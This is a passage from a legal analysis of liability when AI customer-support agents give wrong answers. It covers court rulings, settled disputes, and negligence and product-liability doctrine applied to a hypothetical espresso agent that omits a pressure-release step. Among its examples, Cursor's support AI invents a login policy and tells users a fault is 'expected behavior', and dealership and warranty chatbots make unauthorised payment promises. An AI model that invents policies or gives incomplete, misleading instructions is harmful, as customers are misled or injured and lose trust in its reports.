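The court classed Liang's alleged loss as pure economic loss, so he had to show that the developer had broken a duty of care. It held that a developer must strictly prevent illegal content, warn users clearly that answers may be wrong and use the accuracy measures common in the industry, but does not have to guarantee that every answer is right. The court found no fault because the developer had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the screen where people typed, and had used retrieval. It added that Liang had no evidence of a loss and that the false campus had not materially influenced any decision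 about where to apply, either of which would have defeated the claim.

The difference between the claims helps explain the different result. Liang wanted damages and had to prove both carelessness and a financial loss, while the German claimants had to prove neither because they wanted the statements to stop. The case of Jake Moffatt, the Air Canada passenger, is closer to Liang's because he also asked for money, but he could show what the tickets had cost. Air Canada had also told the tribunal nothing about its chatbot, while the Chinese developer produced evidence of its precautions. This supports the lawyers who thought Air Canada could have fought harder on the standard of care.

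The kind of service matters too. CTILS reports that the court saw no feasible way for the developer to review every answer, because a general-purpose app receives a huge number of unpredictable questions on every subject. A company that sells espresso machines can predict most of what their owners will ask, has the manuals, and presents its agent as a source of help with those machines. Such a company could therefore rely on only part of the developer's defence.

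The courts also viewed users very differently. In a comment printed with Song and Wu's account, a senior judge of the Hangzhou court urges the public to treat AI as an aid to writing and searching, and never to believe it blindly. The judges in Hamm, by contrast, assumed that people tend to trust what a computer tells them. A court's view of users will probably influence how reasonable it finds a customer's reliance on descaling instructions.

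If the espresso accident happened in China, the customer would be in a stronger position than Liang. Burns and a damaged worktop are not pure economic loss, so the court's main reason for caution would not apply. According to CTILS, the court also required a conspicuous warning at the right time and place for specialist questions about personal or property safety. A general notice on the welcome page may not be enough when someone asks how to open a boiler.

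The industry-standard test would favour the deployer, though. CTILS says it requires reliability at the average level of the market. If most support agents use the same retrieval methods and most occasionally omit a safety step, an average agent could pass the test and still injure people. The court required more in specialised fields involving life safety or mental health, such as healthcare, but it is uncertain whether household appliances would qualify. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers also consider it unsettled what extra precautions a provider needs when a wrong answer causes real harm.

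### Sellers that settled without a ruling

In 2026 Zach Giacomelli decided to sell his BMW X3 back to the dealership, BMW Toronto. The dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", texted him an offer of 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, exactly what he still owed on the car. A salesperson then phoned to tell him that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was a mistake, and that the dealership would pay at most 20,000 dollars. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that the dealership reinstated the higher offer after CBC News contacted it. The dealership's sales manager said a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the amount Giacomelli owed as the amount the dealership was willing to pay.

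Giacomelli might have struggled in court because he had replied to the offer by asking for slightly more, and in ordinary contract law a counteroffer ends the original offer. A lawyer whom CBC News consulted still thought he could reasonably believe there was a deal, because the chatbot had then arranged a meeting to "lock it in". The dealership gave way and accepted the extra cost of about 7,000 dollars, so the question didn't have to be settled.

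In 2024, a home warranty company's chatbot assured Robert Brown, a Utah homeowner, that he would receive 3,000 US dollars for a failing air conditioner, the most his warranty allowed. The company admitted that the chatbot had "miscommunicated" but refused to pay, arguing that it was not legally responsible for the chatbot's errors. According to ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful*, Brown went to a television station, KSL-TV, which contacted the state consumer protection agency. The agency quickly persuaded the company to pay.

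Customers acted on their own in the case of Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code. In April 2025 some users found that switching between devices logged them out. When they asked customer support, an email from "Sam" said this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI and the policy did not exist. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the story spread among programmers and some users cancelled their subscriptions. A co-founder then apologised on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug. Goldman mentions no compensation, so the known consequences for the company were lost business and embarrassment.

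Cursor's dispute is the most similar of these to one about an operating instruction, because its users had a technical problem and the support agent told them that nothing was wrong. That answer is annoying when the problem is with a login screen, but it could be dangerous if an espresso machine's owner asked about steam leaking from the boiler cap.

The BMW and Utah payments are weaker evidence of how companies would handle such an accident. Both agents had named a sum, so the companies could settle the disputes by paying it. A customer burned after following a wrong descaling instruction would have no promised sum to claim. The two sides would have to agree on what the burns are worth and whether the answer caused them, and a company might resist much harder. But an injury would probably interest a television station more than a disputed warranty claim.

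These payments also aren't necessarily admissions of legal liability. BMW Toronto said it wanted to "do right" by its customer, which a company can do without owing anything. The cases are public largely because the customers found an audience. They leave out people who complained once and gave up, so they can't be used to estimate how often sellers pay.

### No known ruling on a retailer's agent or an operating instruction

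No court or tribunal is known to have ruled on a retailer's support agent, or on a wrong operating instruction from any company's support agent. Such a ruling may exist, because small-claims tribunals decide many disputes that neither newspapers nor law firms write about, but the better-known cases suggest that it would be unusual. DLA Piper wrote in June 2026 that American courts did not appear to have decided any case like Hamm or Air Canada, although people have sued AI companies over other harms, including alleged damage to mental health. Bunnings changed its assistant after the assistant gave a wrong instruction, and no claim has been reported.

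The gap may exist because agents of this kind are fairly new and most of their mistakes probably cost too little to be worth a lawsuit. Someone with a serious injury might also sue over the product itself and use the chat only as evidence, so the dispute would not look like a chatbot case.

The table sets out the disputes by where and how they ended.

| Forum | Kind of error | Legal basis | Outcome |
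| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamm (Aesthetify) | Invented specialist titles | Unfair competition law | Injunction; not final in June 2026 |
| Munich Regional Court I (Google) | False accusations against two publishers | A company's right to its good name | Interim injunction; Google announced an appeal |
| Hangzhou Internet Court (Liang) | Invented campus and promise of compensation | Fault-based liability; binding promise | Claim dismissed; final |
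| No court; press (BMW Toronto) | Buy-back offer too high | No ruling | Dealership reinstated the offer |
| No court; press and state agency (Utah) | Promise of a 3,000-dollar payment | No ruling | Warranty company paid |
| No court; customers (Cursor) | Invented login policy | No ruling | Apology and cancelled subscriptions |

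## When is a wrong answer negligent misrepresentation?

Without a ruling on a support agent's operating instructions, the best guides are older cases about banks, employers, hospitals and schools, and a few recent writings about AI. Any conclusion drawn from them about an espresso machine is an inference.

### A bank's letter and a job interview

The modern law begins with *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1963. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether its customer Easipower could pay. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, which replied that Easipower was "considered good for its ordinary business engagements". Easipower then went into liquidation. Sapienza University of Rome's case summary, *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, puts the agency's loss at £17,000.

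The agency lost its claim because Heller had written that it gave the reference "without responsibility". But the judges held that Heller would otherwise have owed the agency a duty of care. Until then, someone who lost only money through careless words generally needed a contract to recover it.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), Lord Wilson reviewed the later cases and concluded that the duty still rests on an "assumption of responsibility", meaning that the speaker accepts responsibility to the listener for the statement, expressly or through their conduct. The listener must also have reasonably relied on the statement, and the speaker should have foreseen that reliance.

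*Hedley Byrne* is much less helpful on what counts as careless, because the judges assumed that the bank, Heller, had been careless. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* argues from the trial transcript that the bank was not careless, and that this has harmed the law ever since.

Canadian courts use the five-part test that the Air Canada tribunal borrowed, which comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Queen v. Cognos Inc* (1993). The test requires a duty of care based on a "special relationship", a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. In *Cognos*, an accountant named Douglas Queen moved from Calgary to Ottawa for a job on a computer project. Nobody at the interview told him that head office had not yet approved the funding, and head office cut the project back within five months of his move. The court ruled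 in his favour.

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that each state can adopt or ignore. Section 552, as quoted in vLex's *Negligent Misrepresentation*, covers people who supply false information in the course of business "for the guidance of others in their business transaction". They are liable for financial loss caused by justifiable reliance on the information if they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it.

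The words "business transaction" in section 552 exclude many everyday activities. In *Allen v. Steele* (2011), the Colorado Supreme Court held that people who had consulted a lawyer about a possible lawsuit could not use the section because the consultation did not guide them in a business transaction. Descaling a coffee machine at home almost certainly wouldn't qualify either. Courts in other states apply the section more broadly. In an Iowa case on FindLaw, a student lost his university basketball scholarship after a school counsellor's mistaken advice about eligibility, and the state's Supreme Court let him pursue a claim under section 552.

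### Section 311 and physical harm

Section 311 of the same Restatement, which does not mention business transactions, suits operating instructions better. It makes someone who negligently gives false information liable for the physical harm that results when another person reasonably acts on it. This covers harm to the recipient and to third persons whom the speaker should have expected the action to endanger. The speaker can be negligent either in checking the information or in communicating it.

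The choice of section can matter even when neither side raises it. In *King v. Auto Max* (2024), a customer's suit against a car seller, both sides argued under the rules for financial loss. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania applied section 311 instead because the customer alleged that false information had put him at risk of physical injury.

Section 311 also avoids some of the difficulty of establishing a duty. In *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990), a case about a parole officer's assurances to a woman that she was safe, the Supreme Court of California held that the claim did not require a special relationship. It reasoned that courts require one when a defendant failed to act, but the complaint here was that the officer's words had made her less careful. A customer who opens a hot boiler after reading a list of steps has much the same complaint. In *Smith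 v. Brutger Companies* (1997), however, the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to recognise negligent misrepresentation for physical harm, so a customer in that state would have to rely on other kinds of negligence.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) is a close English equivalent of section 311. Michael Darnley went to a hospital emergency department after a blow to the head. The receptionist told him he would have to wait four to five hours, although a nurse would normally have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage that prompt surgery would largely have prevented. The court held the hospital trust liable because its duty to patients included taking reasonable care not to give misleading information that might foreseeably injure them.

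*Darnley* relied on a hospital's established duty to its patients, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover a company that tells customers how to handle a pressurized boiler. That seems a fairly small extension, since the danger is obvious and the company chose to offer the advice.

### The Misrepresentation Act and advice after the sale

The UK's *Misrepresentation Act 1967* seems to offer an easier claim. Once the customer proves the false statement and the loss, section 2(1) requires the company to show that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so, so the customer does not have to prove carelessness. The company might find this difficult when no human read the statement before the customer did.

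But the section covers only someone who "has entered into a contract after a misrepresentation", and the other party to that contract must have made the statement. The espresso machine's owner doesn't meet the first condition, because they asked only after the sale, and may not meet the second in version A.

The Act could still help a customer who asks before buying. For example, someone might choose a machine because the agent said it was easy to descale, or buy a descaling product because the agent recommended it. The customer would then need to show that the loss resulted from that purchase.

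### Duty to a buyer, a later owner or a bystander

The buyer who typed the question has the most straightforward claim to be owed a duty of care. In the UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), Lord Sumption quotes an earlier judge's list of typical conditions for this duty: the adviser knows what the advice is for, knows it will reach a particular person who will probably act on it without checking elsewhere, and that person acts on it and suffers a loss. A company that invites owners to ask how to look after their machines seems to meet all of these conditions.

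The word "knows" is hard to apply here because nobody at the company knew that this customer was about to open this boiler. *Care for Chatbots* (Wills, 2025) identifies this as a basic problem for Canadian and English law, which assumes that a person who reacts to someone else's situation must know something about it. A language model lets a company react without any human knowing about the situation. Wills proposes redefining knowledge so that a duty can still exist when a model gives individual advice.

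English lawyers are moving towards a similar result by another route. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group chaired by a senior judge, published a legal statement on harm from AI in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UKJT thinks a court would probably treat statements from a chatbot on a business's website as made by or for that business. The UKJT's statement is not binding, and Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that there is no English authority yet on when an AI speaks on someone's behalf.

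A general-purpose AI company has more room to deny that it owes users a duty. The University of Florida's *Negligent AI Speech* describes an essay by Jane Bambauer on whether platforms such as ChatGPT owe their users any duty. A deployer that advertises help with its own products would find a duty harder to deny, especially if, as Gergen argues in *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract*, the essence of the wrong is inviting someone to rely on you.

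A later owner who asks the agent themselves is in the same position as the buyer, because the duty comes from the answer and not from the sale. A later owner who has only an old screenshot from the first owner, and who loses only money, would probably recover nothing. The casino in the Playboy case failed for the same reason. A bank had carelessly confirmed that a gambler was good for £1.6 million, in a letter to a company that had asked on the casino's behalf without revealing this. The casino lost £802,940 and could not recover it, because the bank had accepted responsibility only to the company.

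Physical injury is different, at least where courts follow section 311. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a student there said he assaulted her. The California court let her claim proceed although she had never seen the references. According to an excerpt from an earlier stage of the case, published by the legal research company Alexi, the injured person need not have relied on the statement or even known about it; it is enough that someone else acted on it.

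The neighbour who borrows a badly wired extension cord fits this rule quite well. The customer wired it by following the agent's answer, and a company that explains how to wire a plug should expect other people to touch the cord. A guest standing next to the espresso machine when the cap comes off also fits the rule.

### When a correct answer leaves out a safety step

Every sentence in the espresso agent's answer was true, so the deployer could argue that it made no false statement and only left something out.

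Courts have been reluctant to accept this argument when the speaker chose to address the subject. Cognos's interviewer described a real project but left out that it had no approved funding. The UK Supreme Court called the waiting time given in *Darnley* "incomplete and misleading", and the references in *Randi W.* were misleading half-truths. The deciding factor is the impression the words leave. Someone who asks how to descale a machine and receives a numbered list will naturally assume that it includes every step needed to do the job safely.

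What an answer can misrepresent depends on the question the customer asked. If the customer had only asked which descaling product the shop sells, and the agent had named one, the answer would have created no impression about the boiler. The customer would then have to argue that the company should have volunteered a warning.

The same reasoning applies to other errors. Steps written for a different model are false as an answer about the customer's machine, even if they are correct for that other model. In the Bunnings case, explaining how to replace a plug arguably implied that the customer was allowed to do it, which was untrue in Queensland even if the six steps were technically sound.

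### When is it reasonable to follow the answer?

A claimant can lose because its reliance was unreasonable, even when the defendant made an obvious mistake. In *Steel*, a solicitor emailed a lender that her client was repaying a whole loan, when the client had agreed to repay only part. The lender gave up its security over the client's property and lost almost £370,000. It could have discovered the error by checking its own file, but nobody did. The claim failed because the court held that it was not reasonable for a commercial lender to rely on the other side's solicitor without checking.

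A deployer's comparison of the printed manual to a "file" the customer could have checked is not very convincing. The lender knew the terms of its own deal and was negotiating with the solicitor's client at arm's length, while the espresso machine's owner asked the agent for help because they didn't know what to do. Courts have also been kinder to ordinary consumers. According to Sapienza University of Rome's summary, the House of Lords later thought it reasonable for the buyer of a modest house to rely on a survey prepared for the mortgage lender, because buyers commonly did so.

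How the agent presents its answer should matter as well. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented. It argues that reliance becomes more understandable when the interface conceals uncertainty and sources, and less so when it labels the text as unverified and tells the user to check. A customer who reads a confident list without a link to the manual is closer to the first situation. (Whether a general disclaimer changes this is a separate issue.)

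Reliance looks weaker where the customer had a specific warning in front of them. A label on the boiler cap telling people to release the pressure first would weaken the claim much more than the same warning on page 30 of a manual in a drawer. In Queensland, shops must display a warning sign next to plugs, which might also weaken the claim of a customer who bought the plug there.

### Does one wrong answer in 100 show carelessness?

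Suppose the agent randomly leaves the pressure step out of one in every 100 answers about descaling, and a customer who gets one of those answers is injured. If 10,000 owners ask, about 100 of them will get the dangerous answer, so the deployer can hardly call the error unforeseeable, even if it can point to 99% accuracy. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) similarly argues that invented legal citations are a foreseeable engineering risk if they follow from how a model works and what goes into it.

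A company can foresee the risk that its AI support agent will give a wrong answer, and can take sensible precautions against it. The dispute is whether a court should examine those precautions or the answer itself.

According to Slaughter and May, the UKJT would prefer courts to look for careless acts that allowed the output, such as careless decisions in design, testing and deployment. On this view, the customer must identify something the company did badly. For example, the company may never have tested the descaling question, may have separated warnings from procedures when it split the manual, or may have ignored an earlier complaint about the same omission. The evidence is in the company's test records and logs, which the customer has to obtain and probably needs an expert to interpret.

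The customer must then prove that better precautions would probably have prevented the accident. If the agent makes the omission in one of every 100 answers, a company that asks the descaling question ten times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The company would have to ask 69 times for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about 300 times for a 95% chance. If the omission occurs once in 10,000 answers, an even chance requires almost 7,000 tests. A customer could therefore prove that the company did no testing and still lose, because a reasonable amount of testing would probably have missed the error.

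Wills notes that when someone follows a careless process but the final act is justifiable, courts can find either a breach that did not cause the harm or no breach at all. That choice affects whether using a language model is itself a breach of the standard of care.

An agent that is right 99% of the time overall might still get this one question wrong every time, and a single test of that question would then have revealed the problem. On the system view, the error rate on dangerous questions matters far more than the overall rate.

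The alternative is to judge the answer as if an employee had given it. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* makes a version of this argument, that a company marketing an "intelligent assistant" offers a service comparable to a human secretary's and should be held to that standard for its advice. On the employee view, the customer must prove what the agent wrote and that a competent employee with the manual would have mentioned the pressure. It does not matter why the software omitted it.

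A record of good answers matters very little. In *Steel*, Lord Wilson accepted that the solicitor was usually highly competent, but still found that she had shown "gross carelessness" in one email. In *Darnley*, the court compared one answer with what an averagely competent and well-informed receptionist would have given. Nobody could establish which of two receptionists had spoken to the claimant, and neither remembered the conversation. He won without explaining how the mistake had happened.

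Under the employee view, a company comes close to strict liability when its agent gets wrong a step that is printed in the manual. The company would not be liable for every error, however. If the manual itself had omitted the pressure step, a competent employee might have repeated the mistake without being careless. It would also be unfair to expect a shop assistant to know about a fault that the manufacturer had kept secret.

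The employee view faces a serious legal objection because vicarious liability requires an employee or other person who was careless. The taskforce's final position, discussed in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), is that no one is vicariously liable for an AI tool, because a tool is not a person. If no human made a careless choice, it is hard to identify anyone whose negligence the company would be liable for.

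In *Darnley*, the court held that the trust itself owed the duty, whether it answered patients through medical or non-medical staff. A court could likewise hold that a deployer owes its customers reasonable care in what it tells them, whatever it uses to do so. *Darnley* is less helpful on breach, because the court measured that by what a human receptionist should have known and told the patient.

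Another possibility, considered in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), is to hold agents developed for a specific domain to a higher standard than general-purpose agents working in that domain. The higher standard would apply to the espresso agent. The paper warns that developers might avoid building specialised agents to escape this standard, and customers could end up asking general-purpose agents that know less about their machines.

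English courts will probably begin with the system view, because the taskforce has endorsed it and because ordinary negligence concerns human conduct. But under that view, a customer who lost 6,000 may have to pay an expert more than that to examine the software. A court could reduce this problem by inferring carelessness from the omission of a basic safety step unless the company produces evidence of its precautions. The Air Canada tribunal did roughly this, though it did not describe its reasoning that way. The two views also lead to the same result once a company knows about an error. If another owner had already reported the missing step and the agent was still omitting it a month later, the company would have little defence under either view.

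### Which of the espresso machine's four losses are recoverable?

In version A the manufacturer ran the agent, and in version B the retailer did. The table covers cases in which the customer proves carelessness and reasonable reliance, and the customer's own conduct does not reduce the award.

| Loss | Amount | Version A: manufacturer's agent | Version B: retailer's agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
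| Burns | 4,000 | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Damaged worktop | 500 | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Damaged espresso machine | 900 | Probably recoverable, but easier to dispute | Probably recoverable |
| Renting a replacement | 600 | Depends on the machine | Depends on the machine |

Section 311 and *Darnley* both cover physical injuries like the burns. The damage to the worktop should be recoverable too, because the Restatement counts property damage as physical harm, and English negligence law also covers damage to a claimant's other belongings.

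It is less certain whether damage to the machine itself counts as property damage or economic loss. Some courts treat a product's damage to itself as economic loss, reasoning that the buyer of a defective machine has received less than they paid for, which is a matter for the contract of sale. But this machine worked perfectly until its owner followed bad advice. In version B, the retailer resembles a repairer who breaks a working machine, which is ordinary property damage. In version A, the manufacturer could argue that the agent's answer is part of the machine's instructions, so the product has in effect damaged itself.

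Whether the customer can recover the rent depends on whether a court treats the 900 as property damage. If it does, the cost of renting another machine is recoverable as a consequence of that damage. If not, both sums are pure economic loss, and a home user's claim in the United States would probably fail under section 552 because descaling is not a business transaction. A café owner might do better. In England the customer could still claim both sums by showing that the company had assumed responsibility for its answer, as in *Hedley Byrne*.

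Carelessness should be easier to prove in version A. The manufacturer designed the boiler, wrote the missing step into its manual and probably sells few enough models to test the agent on the dangerous questions about each. A retailer with tens of thousands of products could argue more plausibly that it had to choose what to test, though a pressurized boiler should be among the first products it tests. In version B the customer has no claim for misrepresentation against the manufacturer, whose manual was correct.

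## When does a wrong answer count as a defective instruction or a failure to warn?

A customer can claim negligent misrepresentation, arguing that the agent's answer was careless speech, or bring a product liability claim, arguing that a company supplied an unsafe product. Instructions alone can make a product unsafe, as when the leaflet for a well-built ladder tells people to lean it at the wrong angle.

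The espresso machine's owner could argue that the agent's answer made the machine defective, or that the agent itself is a defective product. The nearest cases concern drugs, a floor sealer, a mushroom guide, aeronautical charts and a chatbot that played fictional characters, so applying either argument to an espresso machine's boiler requires inference.

### Instructions, warnings and the legal tests

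An instruction tells people how to use a product safely, and a warning tells them what the danger is. "Release the pressure and let the machine cool before opening the cap" is an instruction. "Scalding water can burst out of a hot boiler" is a warning. The espresso agent gave neither. People often need both, because an owner who doesn't know the danger may cut the wait short when guests arrive, and one who does may still not know how to release the pressure.

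Many American courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of this area of law. Section 2(c) covers both defective instructions, which are so wrong or incomplete that following them makes a product unsafe, and failure to warn, which means not telling users about a danger that a reasonable maker or seller would have disclosed. Under this section, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. Those instructions or warnings could have come from the seller or from a company earlier in the chain of distribution, such as the manufacturer.

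This test depends heavily on what is reasonable, despite product liability's reputation for being strict. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that strict liability took hold when most cases involved manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Most American courts now apply a reasonableness test to warnings, so a product liability claim gives the customer a fairly small advantage over an ordinary negligence claim. The advantage is probably that the argument centres more on the words that reached the user than on how the company produced them.

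According to the law firm Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, product liability in Canada is a matter of negligence, not strict liability, and both manufacturers and sellers can be liable for insufficient warnings or instructions.

The Supreme Court of Canada showed how specific a warning must be in *Lambert v. Lastoplex Chemicals* (1972). Lambert, an engineer, read the cautions about flames on his cans of floor sealer and turned down the heating so that the furnace would not start. But he left the pilot light burning in the next room, and it ignited the vapour. The court held the manufacturer liable because its labels did not mention pilot lights. By the same reasoning, a support agent that only told the espresso machine's owner, "Take care, the machine may be hot," would probably not have warned them adequately about the pressure.

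### Does the answer make the machine defective?

The customer's main difficulty is that the agent's error came after the sale. The Restatement's definition, quoted in a course outline from NYU Law (2014), requires a product to be defective "at the time of sale or distribution". The espresso machine was sold with a correct manual, so if the agent omits the pressure step eight months later, the manufacturer can reply that the machine was never defective. On a literal reading of section 2(c), the manufacturer would probably be right.

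The reply would be weaker if the customer had asked the agent before buying, because the answer would then be part of what the seller told them at the time of sale. It would also be weaker if the manufacturer had replaced printed manuals with a code on the box that opened the agent. The agent's answers would then be the machine's instructions, and the agent's tendency to omit the step would have existed on the day of the sale. No court is known to have considered such a case, but the customer's argument seems strong.

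A correct printed warning does not always protect a seller. In *Maize v. Atlantic Refining Co.* (1945), a woman died after breathing the fumes of a cleaning fluid called "Safety-Kleen". The can carried a warning about fumes, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the seller because the word "Safety" in large letters could lead a buyer to overlook that warning.

In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the manufacturer printed warnings that its antibiotic Chloromycetin could cause a fatal blood disorder, but its separate, energetic promotion of the drug to doctors conflicted with those warnings. A patient died of the disorder after her doctor prescribed the drug. The California Supreme Court upheld the finding of liability, reasoning that heavy promotion can erode or even cancel an adequate warning, an effect lawyers call dilution.

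The espresso customer has better evidence of dilution than the patient's family had, because the customer can produce the exact words they followed. The family had to persuade a jury that years of advertising had influenced one doctor. Numbered steps for descaling this machine are also much more specific than a salesperson's praise.

Other differences favour the manufacturer. The drug company's promotion came before the doctor prescribed the drug, so it could influence whether the drug was used at all, while the agent answered long after the sale. The promotion was also a deliberate campaign that reached many doctors. If the agent leaves out the pressure step in one of every 100 answers, it is hard to conclude that the machine itself has become unsafe for everyone who owns one. The cases are much more alike if the agent omits the step every time, or tells owners they needn't wait for the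 boiler to cool.

### The duty to warn after the sale

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) avoids the timing problem. It makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. Four conditions must hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people at risk and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the danger.
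- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These conditions are usually hard to meet because a manufacturer may not know who owns a machine it sold ten years ago. A support agent largely removes that difficulty because the owner has contacted the company, named the machine and described the job they are about to do. Adding one more sentence to the reply would also take almost no effort.

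The manufacturer would probably contest the second condition, arguing that it could assume owners knew about the pressure because the warning was in the manual. It could add that section 10 is mainly for dangers discovered after a sale, not for repeating old warnings. The customer could reply that people who ask how to descale a machine have shown that they don't remember the manual. This reply seems persuasive once the company has chosen to explain how to open the boiler. However, not every state recognises a duty to warn after the sale.

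Canadian law is more generous to customers on timing. In *Hollis v. Dow Corning Corp.* (1995), a case about a ruptured breast implant, the Supreme Court of Canada said that a manufacturer's duty to warn continues after the sale and covers dangers discovered later. The espresso customer therefore would not have to show that the machine was defective when they bought it.

Claimants would still have to prove carelessness, which again raises the dispute over how much testing is enough. Torys notes that what counts as foreseeable may change as people learn more about AI's risks.

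Torys also suggests a new kind of claim for failing to tell customers that AI is involved. It would be of limited use here, because an owner who knew they were chatting with software might well have followed the six steps anyway, much as the court in Hamm assumed many consumers would.

### Would the customer have followed a proper warning?

A missing warning matters legally only if it caused the injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's rule that a claimant who never read the warning label cannot show that a better one would have helped. A claimant who already knew of the danger fails for a similar reason. But the court refused to require claimants to allege at the outset that they had a history of following warnings.

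The owner is complaining about the agent's answer, which they read and followed. They carried out its six steps in order, so they would probably have carried out a seventh if the answer had included one. The manufacturer would point out that the owner had a manual and apparently did not read it, but that would be a strong defence only if the complaint were about the manual.

The evidence could also favour the company. If the agent told the owner to unplug the machine and they left it plugged in, a jury might doubt that they would have waited for the boiler to cool if told to. A café owner who had descaled the same machine every month for years would presumably know about the pressure, and would have trouble proving that the omission mattered.

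Courts in many American states apply a heeding presumption, which means they assume the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant proves otherwise. Other states require the claimant to prove this. In *Hollis*, the Supreme Court of Canada asked what the particular patient, rather than a reasonable patient, would have done if adequately warned.

Failure-to-warn claims can be too easy to make, because after almost any accident someone can think of a sentence that would have prevented it. The espresso customer does not have to invent one, because the manufacturer had already printed it in the manual.

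### When the retailer runs the agent

In version A, the manufacturer wrote the warning and its own agent undermined it, so the dilution argument is strongest. In version B, the retailer's agent gave the answer, so the manufacturer can reply that its instructions were adequate and that it doesn't control what retailers tell their customers.

The retailer is also a seller under the Restatement, so the post-sale duty in section 10 can apply to it. Some states protect retailers that merely pass on a manufacturer's defective goods, but a retailer whose agent explained how to open the boiler did more than pass on goods. But the machine had no defect when the retailer sold it, so section 311 of the older Restatement, which covers negligently giving false information, looks like a more natural basis for a claim over the burns.

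The manufacturer might have to act if it learned what the retailer's agent was telling people. Sharkey discusses *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a manufacturer of bare-metal equipment could be liable for not warning about asbestos parts that others added later. The manufacturer was often better placed to warn than the makers of the parts. An espresso maker that received 20 complaints about a large retailer's descaling advice would also be well placed to contact the retailer or alert owners. But an answer on another company's website is not a part of the machine, so a court would have to extend *DeVries* considerably to impose a duty to warn here.

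### Mushrooms and mountains

The customer can also argue that the support agent, or its answer, is itself a product. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also counts other things, such as electricity, as products when they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

Courts have generally refused to treat words as products. In 1988, two enthusiasts ate wild mushrooms they had checked against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, and lost. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Sneed (1991) wrote for a federal appeals court applying California law. He distinguished the physical book, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. He feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people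 from sharing them.

As a compromise, the claimants had proposed limiting strict liability to books that give instructions for dangerous physical activities. Sneed rejected this because he saw no workable line between "How To Exercise Properly" and "How To Live A Good Life". His rejection weakens the espresso customer's case, which concerns instructions for a dangerous physical activity.

The customer would prefer to rely on the cases about aviation charts. In December 1972, a business jet crashed while approaching an airport near Lake Saranac, New York. Its pilots had a Jeppesen approach chart that did not show the highest ground around the airport. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (Gates, 1985), a California appeals court held that the jury should have considered strict liability. The trial judge had thought that strict liability covered only physically dangerous things, such as explosives.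 The appeals court replied that, although a sheet of paper is harmless in itself, few goods could be deadlier than a navigation aid with that omission. Three other appeals court decisions had also treated Jeppesen's charts, or similar ones, as products.

Sneed distinguished the charts from the mushroom guide. He called the charts "highly technical tools", comparable to a compass, and thought the guide was more like a book about how to use one. He added that software might also be such a tool if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. The case did not require him to decide that.

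A descaling answer resembles both a chart and a book. Like a chart, it is technical, users consult it while doing a job rather than to explore ideas, and omitting one fact can injure someone. But like a how-to book, it gives instructions in ordinary words, and Sneed placed even dangerous how-to books outside strict liability.

The reasoning in *Winter* applies poorly to a deployer. Putnam bought finished copies of the book from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it. Sneed found that publishers have no inherent duty to check facts, but he accepted that a publisher could take on that duty. He cited a case that held the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* liable after the magazine gave its seal of approval to a defective product. A company that offers expert help with its own machines seems closer to *Good Housekeeping* than to Putnam.

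The free-speech concern is also weaker for a manufacturer. Section 2(c) already covers the leaflets a manufacturer prints, and it would be odd if a sentence about boiler pressure stopped being part of the product and became pure expression because it appeared in a chat window instead.

Sharkey thinks courts should stop asking whether information is tangible and look at the reasons for product liability, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm. One appeals court called charts products because they were mass-produced and reached the user "without any individual tailoring". A support agent's answer fails that test because the software writes it for one person, but the agent itself may pass. Sharkey suggests that a chatbot sold to everyone in the same form resembles a product, while one trained to imitate a particular law firm's work may resemble a service. An espresso company's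 agent may be custom-made for the company, but every owner who opens the chat uses the same software.

In some states the argument may fail whatever the policy reasons for it. Berbari and Laws point out in *From Code to Courtroom* that Tennessee's and Ohio's product liability statutes define products as tangible things. The argument matters much less in the EU, where the law now expressly counts software as a product.

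### *Garcia*: the app and what its characters wrote

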